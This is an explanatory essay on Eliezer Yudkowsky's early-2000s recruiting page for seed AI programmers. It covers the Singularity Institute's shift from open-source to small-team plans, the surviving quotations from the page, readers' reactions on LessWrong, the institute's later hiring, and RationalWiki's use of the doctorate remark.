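# "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" and the charge of elitism against the Singularity Institute

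## Why the Singularity Institute wanted a small team of exceptional programmers

"So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer" is a web page that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the early 2000s for people who hoped to join a team that would build a self-improving artificial intelligence. The team would be part of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped to found, and the page described the rare abilities he expected of its members. Critics, including the editors of RationalWiki, a volunteer-written wiki about pseudoscience and crank ideas, quote the page as evidence of grandiosity and elitism (the belief that only a tiny, exceptionally gifted group could contribute). Some people who wanted to help the institute said the page put them off.

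The Singularity Institute wanted exceptional programmers because of a theory about how people would build the first general AI. Yudkowsky had not always held this theory, and at the start of 2000 he planned to spread much of the work across volunteers and companies worldwide.

### The institute and what it hoped to build

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the name the organisation took in 2013, quotes the purpose stated on the institute's tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." "Friendly" and "self-improving" were both technical terms.

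A seed AI is a self-improving AI that starts out below or near human ability, or in the words of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself". Each redesign makes the AI a somewhat better programmer for the next one, until it is more capable than any person. Yudkowsky expected this loop to speed up around the human level rather than stall. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and had produced new results in game-playing and circuit design.

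Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI whose goals are and remain good for people. In a design document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected giving an AI an endless list of prohibitions. He distinguished three problems: getting a particular moral decision right, building an AI that can learn what is right, and building an AI that wants to learn it. He thought only the last was specific to Friendly AI. Some wrong moral judgments by the programmers would be acceptable if the AI was built to find and correct them.

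The organisation taking this on was tiny. It began to accept donations in April 2001, and Tyler Emerson became its executive director only in March 2004. Two months later, in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) thanked nine donors for March and April. They had given about $9,000 in total, including $7,000 from one person, and three were giving $10 a month. Emerson was also looking for backers to match a $10,000 appeal that would pay Yudkowsky a "subsistence salary". The project had not started, and the development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Emerson linked to the page under the label "Team member requirements" for anyone thinking of joining them.

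### From an open industry to a private team

*The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published on 1 January 2000, before the institute existed, called for many people to help build a seed AI. He feared that war with nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules, might soon be able to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a seed AI to arrive first. He set 2010 as the target and would have preferred 2005. He argued that no single project could move that fast, because a team on its own would use up its resources on "writing, debugging, and testing a few simple algorithms". So the core of the AI would be open source, with code that anyone could read, use and improve, like the Linux operating system's. Companies would adopt it because it made ordinary software cheaper to write. An industry would grow up around it, and the resulting improvements would be added to the core. The institute would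 start with one or two full-time developers and later employ a couple of dozen people.

Even this open plan required exceptional talent for the hardest work. Yudkowsky thought a new programming language named Flare could go to "any competent and creative programmer", but the first version of the AI core would need "Specialist-level assistance", and the seed AI itself "an immense amount of ultra-top-flight brainpower". He also warned fellow believers against feeling superior to other contributors, since belief in the cause "doesn't mean you're any good as a coder". So he wanted exceptional programmers before he wanted a small team. The January 2000 plan differed from its successor in also having useful work for a large number of good but unexceptional programmers.

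The open plan lasted eight months. Timelines gives 1 September 2000 as the date of the notice in which Yudkowsky declared large parts of it obsolete. The notice, as he last changed it in April 2001, states that the institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method", and that the long technological timeline has shrunk to "three stages of a seed AI designed by a private research team". He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might allow a team to build one with fewer resources than he had supposed. The old strategy would remain as a fallback if the problem turned out to be less tractable.

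### The exchange of July 2001

Ten months later, a poster using the name Reason asked on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress, why the institute had no project on SourceForge, an open-source hosting site, and what harm ten or twenty part-time programmers could do. Yudkowsky (2001) replied on 12 July, in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, that he "used to plan that way" but had changed his mind after reading Eric S. Raymond, a leading writer on open source. He argued that open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first system of its type. It also needs running code that does something impressive, and a general intelligence might take a great deal of programming before it did anything at all. Finally, open source suits loosely coordinated contributors, whereas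 an AI would probably need "a very tightly knit team", above all at the beginning.

Reason (2001), in *RE: question for the singularity institute people*, accepted a tight team only for the first design. Reason suggested that the institute then define a framework and the interfaces between its components, publish it, and see who turned up to build the components. In every project Reason had encountered, at least 80 percent of the programming time went into completing things already specified and prototyped, and Reason questioned why an AI would be different.

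Yudkowsky's second reply, later the same day, best explains the page. He granted that if some aspect of the work could be isolated and clearly defined, it could go to "a loosely associated programmer", perhaps a part-time volunteer, though still inside a closed-source project. He thought the rest would require "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and he expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

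Yudkowsky and Reason disagreed about whether anyone can write the specification in advance. If a few people can, the work can be divided in the usual way and Reason is right. If the specification keeps changing as the work goes on, each programmer is also a designer and has to understand the design. Neither had evidence from a finished general AI, because there was none, and Yudkowsky phrased his claims as opinions. Those claims were also modest compared with what came later. A capable person can acquire deep understanding, and nothing in the exchange requires a genius. Yudkowsky's reasons in both posts were about software engineering, and he didn't mention danger.

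He had added that the institute might open-source its tools, and eleven days later it formally began developing Flare, a programming language it cancelled in 2003. Flare is a sign that the institute expected people to write out a mind in code, using a language made for the purpose.

### The argument for a high bar

Yudkowsky makes the fuller case for exceptional people across several writings, starting from the claim that the obstacle is a lack of insight rather than a lack of code. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed the past failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would yield everything that minds do. He took intelligence to be "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". But a larger program would not be enough, since a mind needs specific complexity, and complexity for its own sake is "worse than useless".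 Somebody has to work out which complexity a mind needs, and more programmers can produce more code without getting any closer to knowing that.

In the same paper, Yudkowsky argued that the parts of a mind cannot be designed separately. He described intelligence as a system of interdependent subsystems and compared them to organs, since removing a person's heart stops the whole body rather than making it less efficient. He used a calculation to show how severe such dependence can be. If five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each occurred independently in 20 percent of a population, one individual in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye (0.2⁵).

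Yudkowsky used that calculation to explain why members of a species share their complex organs, not to choose programmers, but it also shows why interdependence would raise the standard for programmers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI has five subsystems and fails unless all five are right. If each designer succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole system will work about 59 percent of the time. If each succeeds 99 percent of the time, it will work about 95 percent of the time. The gap narrows if a team can test and repair each part separately, as software teams ordinarily do, so the argument depends heavily on the belief that builders can learn little from one part of a mind on its own.

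Another reason was the harm an error could do, since at stake was "simply, the future of humanity". In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for a jump to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and to allow no irrecoverable error in the first version that passes the human level: "Get it right the first time". He compared this to engineering a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes half the expected traffic but a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much. He also thought the fast jump was the most likely course of events, not just a safety margin.

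His own document also gives an argument for a lower bar. He treated programmer error as nearly certain and wanted an architecture that could recover from it. The sturdier the architecture, he wrote, "the less programmer competence need be postulated". On that view, the few people who design the architecture must be very good, but the bar is lower for those who later teach the AI about particular moral questions.

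Yudkowsky may also have given the danger little weight at first. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that even after taking up Friendly AI he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". By May 2004 the institute had a policy on the danger. Emerson wrote that it would not begin a project with a major potential for existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future, without proof that the net result would be good for everyone. Fear of catastrophe seems to have strengthened a preference for a small team that Yudkowsky already held for other reasons.

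Yudkowsky concluded from this that a few outstanding people are better than many good ones. If everyone has to understand the whole design, and anyone's mistake could be fatal, a weaker member may leave the team worse off. He thought of ability as a threshold. *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an eager volunteer who, in Yudkowsky's judgment, "didn't have a hope" of doing Friendly AI work. The volunteer retorted that if a master's degree in chemistry was not enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find help. According to Timelines, in April 2003 Yudkowsky told readers of SL4, a mailing list where he and early supporters discussed AI, that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers".

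The premises do not fully support this conclusion. Even if every member must understand the design, that does not establish how rare such people are, or how anyone could recognise them before there was a design to test them on. The fear of a fatal mistake is also a reason to have more people check the work. In *The Plan to Singularity* Yudkowsky had valued open source for its testing and debugging, and because outsiders "contribute intelligence as well as labor". A small, closed team gives up most of that help on the project where an unnoticed error would do the most harm.

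The claims about insight and about inseparable parts both depend on the belief, which Yudkowsky held openly, that people would design an AI by hand. Evolution is an unintelligent process, he wrote in 2002, but "AI will be created by the intelligent processes that are humans", who can plan how the subsystems will fit together. He knew that neural networks could learn from examples, but he did not think this led to general intelligence, and granted only that they could be trained on any problem easy enough for the available computing power. If training can produce the subsystems and the links between them, nobody has to understand each one for the whole to work, and large organisations can divide up the labour of gathering data, running hardware and testing results. The leading AI systems of the 2020s were built this way. The claim about catastrophic error does not depend on hand design, since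 a trained system can be as dangerous as a written one and its makers may understand it less. But that claim is a reason for care and competence, and without the other two it gives no particular reason to keep the team small.

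## What the page said and which copies survive

Full copies of the page are harder to find than quotations from it. Without a full copy, any description has to rely on passages that other people copied and on what readers remembered. The longest extracts come from the blogger Jeff Kaufman's *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), which reproduces three passages. Readers on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, also quoted two sentences and paraphrased other parts.

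Kaufman's extracts probably make the page look more extreme than it was. A machine-learning researcher had cited the page as clearly the work of a crank, and Kaufman chose the extracts to "give the flavor". They preserve Yudkowsky's tone well but leave out most of what he wrote about the abilities and character he wanted in the core team.

Yudkowsky wrote the page in about 2002 or 2003. Kaufman dates it to 2003 and says Yudkowsky was 24, which would place it in the second half of that year, but Kaufman may have worked out the age from the date. A LessWrong commenter dated the page to about 2002, and Yudkowsky did not correct the date in his reply. He had finished the page by May 2004, when Emerson linked to it in the institute's bulletin.

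### Core work and separable work

Part of the page's order can be reconstructed. According to one LessWrong reader, Yudkowsky spent several pages on how good the programmers of a Friendly AI would have to be before he mentioned a programming language. The passage on jobs for less exceptional programmers refers to an account of cognitive science "below", so that account came later. A passage on why he had been so discouraging refers to what he had "written above", and probably came near the end.

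The best evidence of what the page said about the core team is that same reader's paraphrase, that the very best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. Yudkowsky's own wording is missing, and the reader was complaining, so the paraphrase may be stronger than the original. Another reader remembered being told that anyone below some absurdly high IQ should just give the institute money, but then explained that the IQ threshold was their own interpretation and that the page probably hadn't mentioned IQ at all.

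The claim about the best programmers makes more sense if Yudkowsky thought that programming was only part of the job. Taken literally, it sounds like a contradiction, since somebody has to be the best available. Starglider, who had been a research associate at the institute from about late 2004 to late 2005, set out a view of this kind in *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence*. Starglider ranked AI design above software architecture and everyday coding, general AI design above that, and the formal theory of Friendly AI higher still, and thought a weakness at any level could ruin the work. On this view, a superb programmer might still be unable to design a mind or make its goals safe. Yudkowsky may have divided up the skills differently.

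There is direct evidence about the less demanding jobs. Yudkowsky expected some tasks to be separable from "deep AI issues", and he thought "any decent True Hacker" could understand and do them. ("Hacker" here is programmers' slang for an unusually skilled and devoted programmer, not a criminal.) These tasks might provide "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", though he warned that competition for them would be very tight. He would look mainly for programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output". Kaufman cut some words just before that list, but the list almost certainly describes the same jobs, because the passage ends with Yudkowsky hoping for "the best True Hackers we can find".

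A decent hacker could do the work, but only the best would get it. Yudkowsky explained that the number of places would depend on how many tasks were separable. This follows from his belief that the parts of a mind depend on one another too closely for people to design them separately. If he was right, little of the programming could be separated from the core, and the few jobs that could be would attract far more good programmers than the team could use. The standard for these jobs was therefore high because there were few places, whereas the core team's high standard came from the difficulty of the work.

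The page was also stricter than Yudkowsky's position in July 2001, when he was willing to give separable work to part-time volunteers. On the page he was choosing people to hire, and he wanted steady output from them. The word "nongeniuses" also implies that the normal team member would be a genius, which goes beyond the deep understanding he asked of the team in 2001.

According to a LessWrong reader, people who qualified for neither kind of job could give money. The reader summarised the choices for someone who was not a genius as donating or trying for one of the few programming places. Kaufman's extract confirms that there were programming places but does not cover donations. Yudkowsky had just said that the requirements applied only to people who wanted to join the development team. The reader answered that the page still gave the impression that the institute had no use for anyone except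 donors and programmers.

### The doctorate and the choice of Java

The page's best-known sentence is about formal education. In it, Yudkowsky writes that he is "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", but that he is "not one to hold someone's reckless youth against them" and that having acquired such a doctorate "doesn't mean you should be permanently disqualified". Kaufman and an earlier LessWrong commenter quote the whole sentence identically, which is good evidence for the wording, though both may have copied it from the same place.

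Its position on the page is less certain. Kaufman puts it between the passages on jobs and discouragement, but he joins his extracts with the word "Or", so their order may be his own. Yudkowsky could easily have placed it near the account of cognitive science, where he discussed what applicants should know.

The sentence is a joke that expresses a serious opinion, and it works only if the reader can believe that Yudkowsky thinks poorly of academic AI. He says outright that people with doctorates remain eligible, but he presents the degree as a youthful mistake that an applicant has to live down, and "negatively useful" means worse than no training at all.

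None of the surviving extracts includes Yudkowsky's reason for that opinion. He had argued in 2002 that AI researchers went wrong by looking for one simple principle behind intelligence, and he may have thought that a doctorate taught people to make the same mistake. Starglider's complaint was more practical. A new university researcher would probably have to assist on somebody else's project, and would have to publish in small pieces without too much novelty, which suits general AI badly. But Starglider also said that commercial AI research was one of the few areas of computing where a PhD made a big difference to getting a job. Someone could accept that whole complaint about universities and still think a doctorate worth having, so it supports a much milder claim than Yudkowsky's.

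Yudkowsky was more encouraging about cognitive science, writing that knowing some of the basics in advance "may also prove very helpful", even for people applying to do the separable tasks. He seems to have objected to a particular academic training in AI rather than to learning from cognitive science.

Yudkowsky wrote, "We will probably, but not definitely, end up working in Java." According to a LessWrong reader, the page mentioned Java twice. Java was an ordinary commercial language, so the choice surprised readers who had just learned how extraordinary the programmers would have to be. It was also a retreat from the institute's earlier hopes for its own language, Flare. Kaufman quotes a document on Flare's goals in which its developers expected to "solve problems in Flare that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". If the page dates from 2002, Yudkowsky had stopped relying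 on Flare before the institute cancelled it. If it dates from late 2003, Java was probably Flare's replacement.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted to discourage applicants

Yudkowsky told readers that he had written much of the page "for the express purpose of scaring people away". He added that it was also true to the best of his knowledge, so he did not intend the high standard as a bluff.

He argued that the warning would not harm the institute. Much of the page, he wrote, was obvious to anyone with "a sharp sense of Singularity ethics", apparently meaning an understanding of what was morally at stake in creating an intelligence greater than any human's. He said the people he eventually hired would not have needed the whole page, because "a hint was enough to fill in the rest of the pattern". He treated the ability to work out the requirements unaided as a sign of suitability.

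This works as a filter only if the people who understand the requirements also judge correctly that they meet them. A careful person who understands how much harm an error could do has good reason to doubt their own ability. An overconfident person can read the same warning and apply anyway. A stern web page was unlikely to deter the eager volunteer in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, who argued back. A text like this could therefore lose some applicants Yudkowsky wanted and keep some he didn't. He would have had trouble noticing, because people who never applied would not have told him why.

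In a forum post written no earlier than 2007, Starglider told a future university student that the page "still applies" to anyone who hoped to work on general AI and had an inkling of how important and dangerous that was. Starglider also gave a more concrete standard than any in the surviving extracts. He or she estimated that a highly intelligent, competent programmer with a strong grounding in computer science would need two to four years of intensive study before having a real chance of useful progress, and called it "probably hopeless" for people without those traits. A student could plan a course of study around this standard, severe as it is, but not around a warning that the world's best programmers might fall short.

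### Copies and later standing

The wiki of Accelerating Future, a futurist website, hosted a copy of the page. A LessWrong commenter gave that address, noted that the link had been broken for a long time, and asked where the page could now be found. The commenter wanted somebody to put the page back online, or Yudkowsky to disclaim it publicly. Emerson linked to the page in 2004, so it was online years before LessWrong existed, but the link does not show whether the Accelerating Future copy was the original.

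It is unclear when the page went offline, and there is no sign that Yudkowsky revised it. The sentences on the doctorate and on Java are the same in Kaufman's extracts as in the earlier LessWrong quotations, though other parts of the page may have changed. A readable copy still existed in July 2017, when Kaufman quoted from it at length and Yudkowsky skimmed the page after Kaufman wrote to him about it.

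Yudkowsky never clearly withdrew the page. On LessWrong he said it needed updating and that he had not looked at it in a long while. In 2017 Kaufman asked him whether he saw it as a scientist might see an old paper, with weak conclusions that the field had left behind, or whether he wanted to retract it. Yudkowsky answered that it was more like the old paper.

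## How would-be helpers read the page and whom the institute recruited

Anna Salamon (2009), who worked at the institute, wrote in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* that more than one "brilliant, capable person" had never contacted it because they weren't sure they were "good enough". She was looking for volunteers to live in a shared house in the San Francisco Bay Area and join the institute's projects. The institute would cover room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but pay no other stipend. Her notice was on LessWrong by 1 December 2009, and much of what we know about how would-be helpers took Yudkowsky's page comes from the comments below the notice.

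### The Visiting Fellows thread

Salamon's readers brought up the page, which she had not mentioned. One asked who could blame people for staying away when the page "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'". The same reader allowed that Yudkowsky, unlike most readers, constantly met people who thought Friendly AI would be easy. The reader who complained that the page described only donors and programmers as useful also said that it had discouraged them. Having since heard from others that they might be of some use after all, this reader wrote, "Submitted an application today."

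Two more commenters said they had once formed the same impression, partly because of the page. One of them added that almost everyone they had discussed it with outside the institute had formed it too. Another commenter said the page always made them think of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but guessed that Yudkowsky's real minimum was much lower.

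These few people had all stayed interested enough to read a recruitment notice. Anyone who gave up for good is missing from the thread, so we can't use it to estimate how many helpers the institute lost because of the page. The page also wasn't the only source of self-doubt. A Swedish software developer who had spent five weeks at the 2009 summer programme recalled worrying beforehand about not being "anywhere near talented enough", and did not blame the page. The institute's next notice, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), may not have helped. It told readers not to be intimidated, then said that the institute contained most of the smartest people its author had ever met.

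Yudkowsky replied that the high bar applied to "the Final Programming Team of the End of the World", not to everyone who wanted to work for the institute "in any capacity whatsoever". He was certain the document needed updating. He said people who wrote to him rather than to Salamon would get his attention by mentioning something like the Mathematical Olympiad. He also said that Salamon and others close to Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, could cooperate with a much wider range of people than he could.

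His account of the bar agrees with the page, which limited its requirements to the development team. But the institute had changed since the page was written. In 2004 it had two confirmed team members and hardly any money, so donating or programming may have been a fair list of the ways to help. By 2009 Salamon could offer work on academic papers, popular writing, videos, websites and "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". She listed mathematical or philosophical brilliance as one optional advantage among many, along with legal training, social skills and the ability to get mundane things done. Someone who had read only the page would not have known about these jobs.

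Salamon also encouraged doubtful people to apply and let the institute say no, whereas Yudkowsky had written much of the page to scare people off. She argued that reading one more application takes little effort, while missing a capable person would be a serious loss. When an 18-year-old who had left high school asked in the thread which skills to develop, she urged him, and anyone else serious about the subject, to email her.

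The difference in the jobs explains only part of this. A bad choice of visiting fellow would waste some money and attention, whereas Yudkowsky thought a bad choice of core programmer could be disastrous. That is a reason to hire very selectively, but not to discourage people from applying, as the page did, since an application takes about as little time to read whatever the job. A better defence of the page, which its critic in the thread partly made, is that Yudkowsky had to deal with a steady stream of overconfident volunteers, and turning them away took time.

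### Why Java?

The thread's longest technical argument was about the page's remark that the team would probably work in Java. One reader could not tell whether this was a joke, given how much ability the page demanded. Another compared it to announcing a time machine and then solemnly explaining that the supplies would come from Target, the discount chain.

Yudkowsky answered that he had wanted a reasonably fast language that could spread work over many processors and run programs in a tight sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the computer. He also wanted large companies to have already debugged it thoroughly, and "above all" he did not want C++, a widely used but error-prone language. He had expected Java to fit by the time coding started "in a few years", and he now added "HAH!" to that forecast. Other languages were better designed, but none had the same commercial effort behind it.

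A commenter objected that a team of geniuses would write its own programming language, probably for fun while waiting for the theory of Friendly AI. Someone else replied that the team would then have to spend energy rebuilding editors and other tools, and would be cut off from other developers. The institute had started its own language, Flare, but cancelled it in 2003. Its staff later explained that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve.

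More importantly, Yudkowsky said he would no longer worry much about the choice of language. He thought anyone able to write an AI could write it in C, an older and more basic language, "because AI is not a coding problem". One reader was uneasy about C because a common kind of memory error might let a program overwrite the AI's goals. Another answered that ruling out such errors would be trivial compared with everything else the builders would have to prove. Yudkowsky also said he had abandoned the design in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, his 2002 paper, which treated a mind as a set of inseparable subsystems. So by the end of 2009 he had given up both the language and the design he had in mind around the time he wrote the page. He still wanted exceptional people, but "programmer" no longer described their work well.

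### Skills that nobody could advertise for

In the same thread a commenter asked why the institute was recruiting from LessWrong, "a predominantly amateur talent pool", instead of Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. Yudkowsky replied that those places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, young stars of other kinds, experienced older ones, and as much variety of genius as he could fit into a very small group. The professional skills he needed did not exist yet, he said, so he looked for talent and speed of learning. He wrote that most people did not realise how impossible it was "to put up a job ad for the skills you need", and that LessWrong was probably as close as he could get.

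This helps to explain why the page describes the sort of person who might learn the job, since an employer cannot ask for experience in work nobody has done. The employer also has to rely on indirect evidence. A commenter called alexflint, who knew the programming olympiads and was working on a doctorate, doubted that olympiad results were the best such evidence, because skill at solving small, well-defined problems did not necessarily carry over to research, where people have to build up a body of work, see connections between theories and guess which direction will pay off. He had also met "deeply brilliant superstars" at Google, and thought the institute should try to recruit there.

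Yudkowsky gave no evidence in the exchange that olympiad winners were better at inventing a new field than good researchers. A medal shows unusual ability and is easy to check. Research achievements are closer to the work he had in mind, but few people have them at the age at which he hoped to recruit.

### "IQ below 9000"

The page came up again in a later LessWrong thread. Zetetic, a student of mathematics, computer science and philosophy, had started the thread to ask how to become a general AI researcher. One reader with a similar background said they would find this work more meaningful than anything else, but doubted they were the right person for something so important and sensitive. Others suggested doing the research without running the result, asking better-qualified people to check it, or working on a smaller problem under somebody established. The reader replied that everything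 Yudkowsky had said suggested otherwise, and that they hoped at most for a "VERY far removed sub-sub-problem".

When pressed for a source, the reader remembered some writing that gave "the strong impression" that anyone with an IQ below 9000 should do nothing except give the institute money. They said this sounded weird and that they might be misremembering. Other commenters identified the page, and the reader confirmed it and explained that the figure of 9000 was "me interpreting".

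The recollection is therefore fair evidence of the page's effect, though poor evidence of what it said. The reader had forgotten the title and the argument but still remembered the conclusion that people like them should keep out. They had also forgotten the part about separable programming jobs, which was meant for people hoping for a smaller problem.

Another commenter, probably Zetetic, did not recall Yudkowsky ever arguing against dividing up the work. This commenter reasoned that if you trust someone to build a Friendly AI cautiously, you should also trust them to pick out sub-problems and recognise when someone has solved them. Someone designing one component, such as a system for combining and generalising concepts, would not need to be especially careful at first. The Friendly AI specialists could review the best attempts later and work out how to fit them together.

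This is more or less what Reason had proposed on the Extropians list in 2001, with a safety inspection added at the end. The inspection could go wrong because, if the parts of a mind depend closely on one another, checking that a component is safe inside the whole system may take nearly as much understanding as designing it. Secrecy was also a worry, since a working component would be just as useful to people who ignored the inspection. Neither difficulty applies much to mathematical questions that can be stated on their own, and the institute's research was moving toward such questions.

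### Whom the institute took on

The institute's own accounts from 2011 show that its staff were doing very different work from the team Yudkowsky had described, and that nobody was programming a seed AI. Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed several of them and published his notes. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and two others were preparing work for a conference on general AI. Jasen Murray ran the fellows programme, whose members were working on models of friendliness and on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. The staff hoped to build a Friendly AI team "down the line", and thought the project might then cost several million dollars a year.

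The fellows cost about $15,000 a month, which over a full year would be $180,000, or more than a third of the institute's total spending of roughly $500,000. The notes differ on whether all the fellows received $1,500 a month on top of room and board, or only Murray and two colleagues. Full-time salaries ran from $36,000 for Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. The programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations, so some of the people it brought in, or people they knew, evidently gave money as well as time. According to one participant, Yudkowsky was not involved in the programme.

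Karnofsky agreed that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team. His view depended heavily on whether the institute had people with rare insight and ability, and he thought such people should be able to produce results that would impress outsiders. He suggested commercial products in harmless areas like speech recognition and translation. The staff accepted that an outsider might reasonably wait for more evidence, and said they were trying to publish more. They were less sure about products, because anything generally useful for building AI might help someone build a dangerous one. The institute, like its own applicants, was being asked to show unusual talent for a job nobody had yet done.

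Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in late 2011, recruited for both senior and junior roles. In 2012 he hired a few remote researchers to work at least twenty hours a week, at rates from $14 an hour. He wanted people with "some measure of genuine curiosity". His first test asked applicants to review the research on how people change their habits. He later decided it took too long and had screened out too many capable people, so he replaced it with a shorter one and invited those he had rejected to try again. He was still accepting applications that December.

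His plan for a Friendly AI team, dated 6 June 2012, was as demanding as anything known from the page. Members would need roughly the mathematical ability of an Olympiad medallist and would have to be trustworthy, altruistic, determined, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. He called them "superhero mathematicians" and thought the number of people on Earth who qualified "may be very close to 0".

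Yudkowsky had expected the right people to need only a hint, but Muehlhauser concluded that if almost nobody qualified, the institute would have to train people. It would start with those who had the mathematical ability, which he considered the hardest trait to change. It would then teach them about AI risk and rationality, select the most committed and trustworthy, and give them a three-month trial. In a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, he proposed sponsoring olympiads and programming contests, and ensuring that each interested student had a "next person" to talk to.

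Muehlhauser did not think it obvious that the institute should host such a team, and some readers had stronger doubts. One pointed out that the plan seemed to include only one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, with mathematicians around him, and asked who would catch his mistakes. The reader argued that if the institute could not find a second such thinker, that was reason enough not to build the team. In another LessWrong discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a commenter asked how talented a team would have to be before its attempt at a Friendly AI did more good than harm. A weaker team might build a dangerous AI by accident, leak advances to others or start an arms race. This is a better argument for high recruiting standards than any appeal to genius, because it allows that no available team may be good enough.

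The work did become easier to share. Muehlhauser wanted to write up the open problems in Friendly AI and send them even to people who did not think AI was dangerous, hoping the problems themselves would attract them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, published *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which records Yudkowsky's plan to describe a set of these problems as quickly as possible, perhaps first on Facebook. MIRI, as the institute was by then called, was running workshops for outside mathematicians and computer scientists, and one researcher was still developing a result from the November 2012 workshop. The commenter who had wanted to divide up the work was at least partly right, because outsiders could take on pieces of the theory, though nobody had yet shown that the pieces would together produce a safe AI.

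### After the plan to build

MIRI no longer plans to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI. It wants governments to agree to halt the development of more capable general AI, and Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue for this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To achieve this, MIRI has to persuade politicians and the public, so it can use many of the writers, lawyers and organisers for whom the page had no place.

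In the same book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe today's AI systems as grown rather than crafted. Engineers at large companies design a training process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network, but they don't understand in detail how the result works. Yudkowsky's picture of a small team writing the AI itself, probably in Java, was therefore wrong for the leading systems. His opinion of how hard Friendly AI would be has not been tested in the same way, because nobody has yet shown how to make an AI that is far more capable than people and be confident that it will stay good for them. Some people who follow the problem still think it demands more brainpower than building general AI. One reason they give is that developers can measure whether a system has improved at a task, but find it much harder to tell whether it will keep the same goals as it becomes more capable. If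 they are right, the field needs exceptional people to work on safety, but those people need not all belong to one small team.

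## The doctorate quotation and the charges of elitism and grandiosity

Critics who quote the page usually choose the sentence in which Yudkowsky is "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful". A doctorate is one of the few signs of ability that someone outside a field can check. If a doctorate counted against an applicant, outsiders needed another way to judge ability, and they asked for one repeatedly over the following decade.

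One LessWrong commenter quoted the whole sentence and asked how to interpret it. The commenter had no formal education, had worked as a baker and on road construction, and had only recently begun to learn mathematics. To the commenter, following the site's arguments seemed to require an advanced education, but its founder seemed to call such an education harmful. The commenter added that LessWrong seemed to recommend earning money for Friendly AI research and for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), but that anyone who studied long enough to judge that advice would earn little for years.

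Yudkowsky was writing for people who wanted to join one team, and he meant doctorates in AI, but the commenter took him to mean advanced education in general. The person whose post they were discussing replied that the quotation was "a single statement made by a single person". This person added that nobody had to believe everything Yudkowsky wrote, and that many people could improve their reasoning with a fairly small amount of study while still earning a living.

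That is a sensible answer about the quotation. The commenter then asked a harder question, how an outsider could tell that the people on LessWrong were unusually good thinkers when the main evidence was their own word. Another reader listed how they had benefited from the site, including a final break with religion and a clear account of quantum physics, but a sceptic could not have checked much of that either.

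### RationalWiki's version

RationalWiki's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, in a copy from 2021, uses the doctorate sentence twice under the heading "Genius or crank?" The editors claim that Yudkowsky thinks most PhDs are "pretty ordinary compared to the people he hobnobs with". They support this with a passage in which he calls the researchers at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) "ordinary" and ranks them below John McCarthy and Peter Norvig, two leading figures in AI. The doctorate sentence comes next, with nothing in between to show that it is from a different text. A few lines later, the editors write that Yudkowsky "believes" a doctorate in AI to be "a net negative" for work on seed AI, and cite the same sentence in a footnote.

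The passage about ordinary researchers is from *Above-Average AI Scientists*, which Yudkowsky posted in September 2008, at least five years after he probably wrote the page. After mentioning McCarthy and Norvig in that post, he places the researchers at about "the level of above-average scientists". The post does not include the doctorate sentence. An editor may have put the two quotations side by side without meaning to present them as one, but they read as a single argument that AI researchers are ordinary and so their degrees are worse than useless. That argument is in neither the 2008 post nor the surviving extracts of the page.

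The lead-in also misstates the comparison. Yudkowsky was comparing AGI researchers with the best people in mainstream AI, and both of his examples had doctorates. He even thought the average person at an AGI conference was "visibly one level up" from the average person at a mainstream AI conference he had attended.

RationalWiki's "believes" is closer to the truth, since the joke expressed a serious opinion and "net negative" is a fair paraphrase of "negatively useful". But the editors' own statement leaves out "tempted to say" and Yudkowsky's assurance that people with doctorates could still apply, which makes his opinion look more settled than it was.

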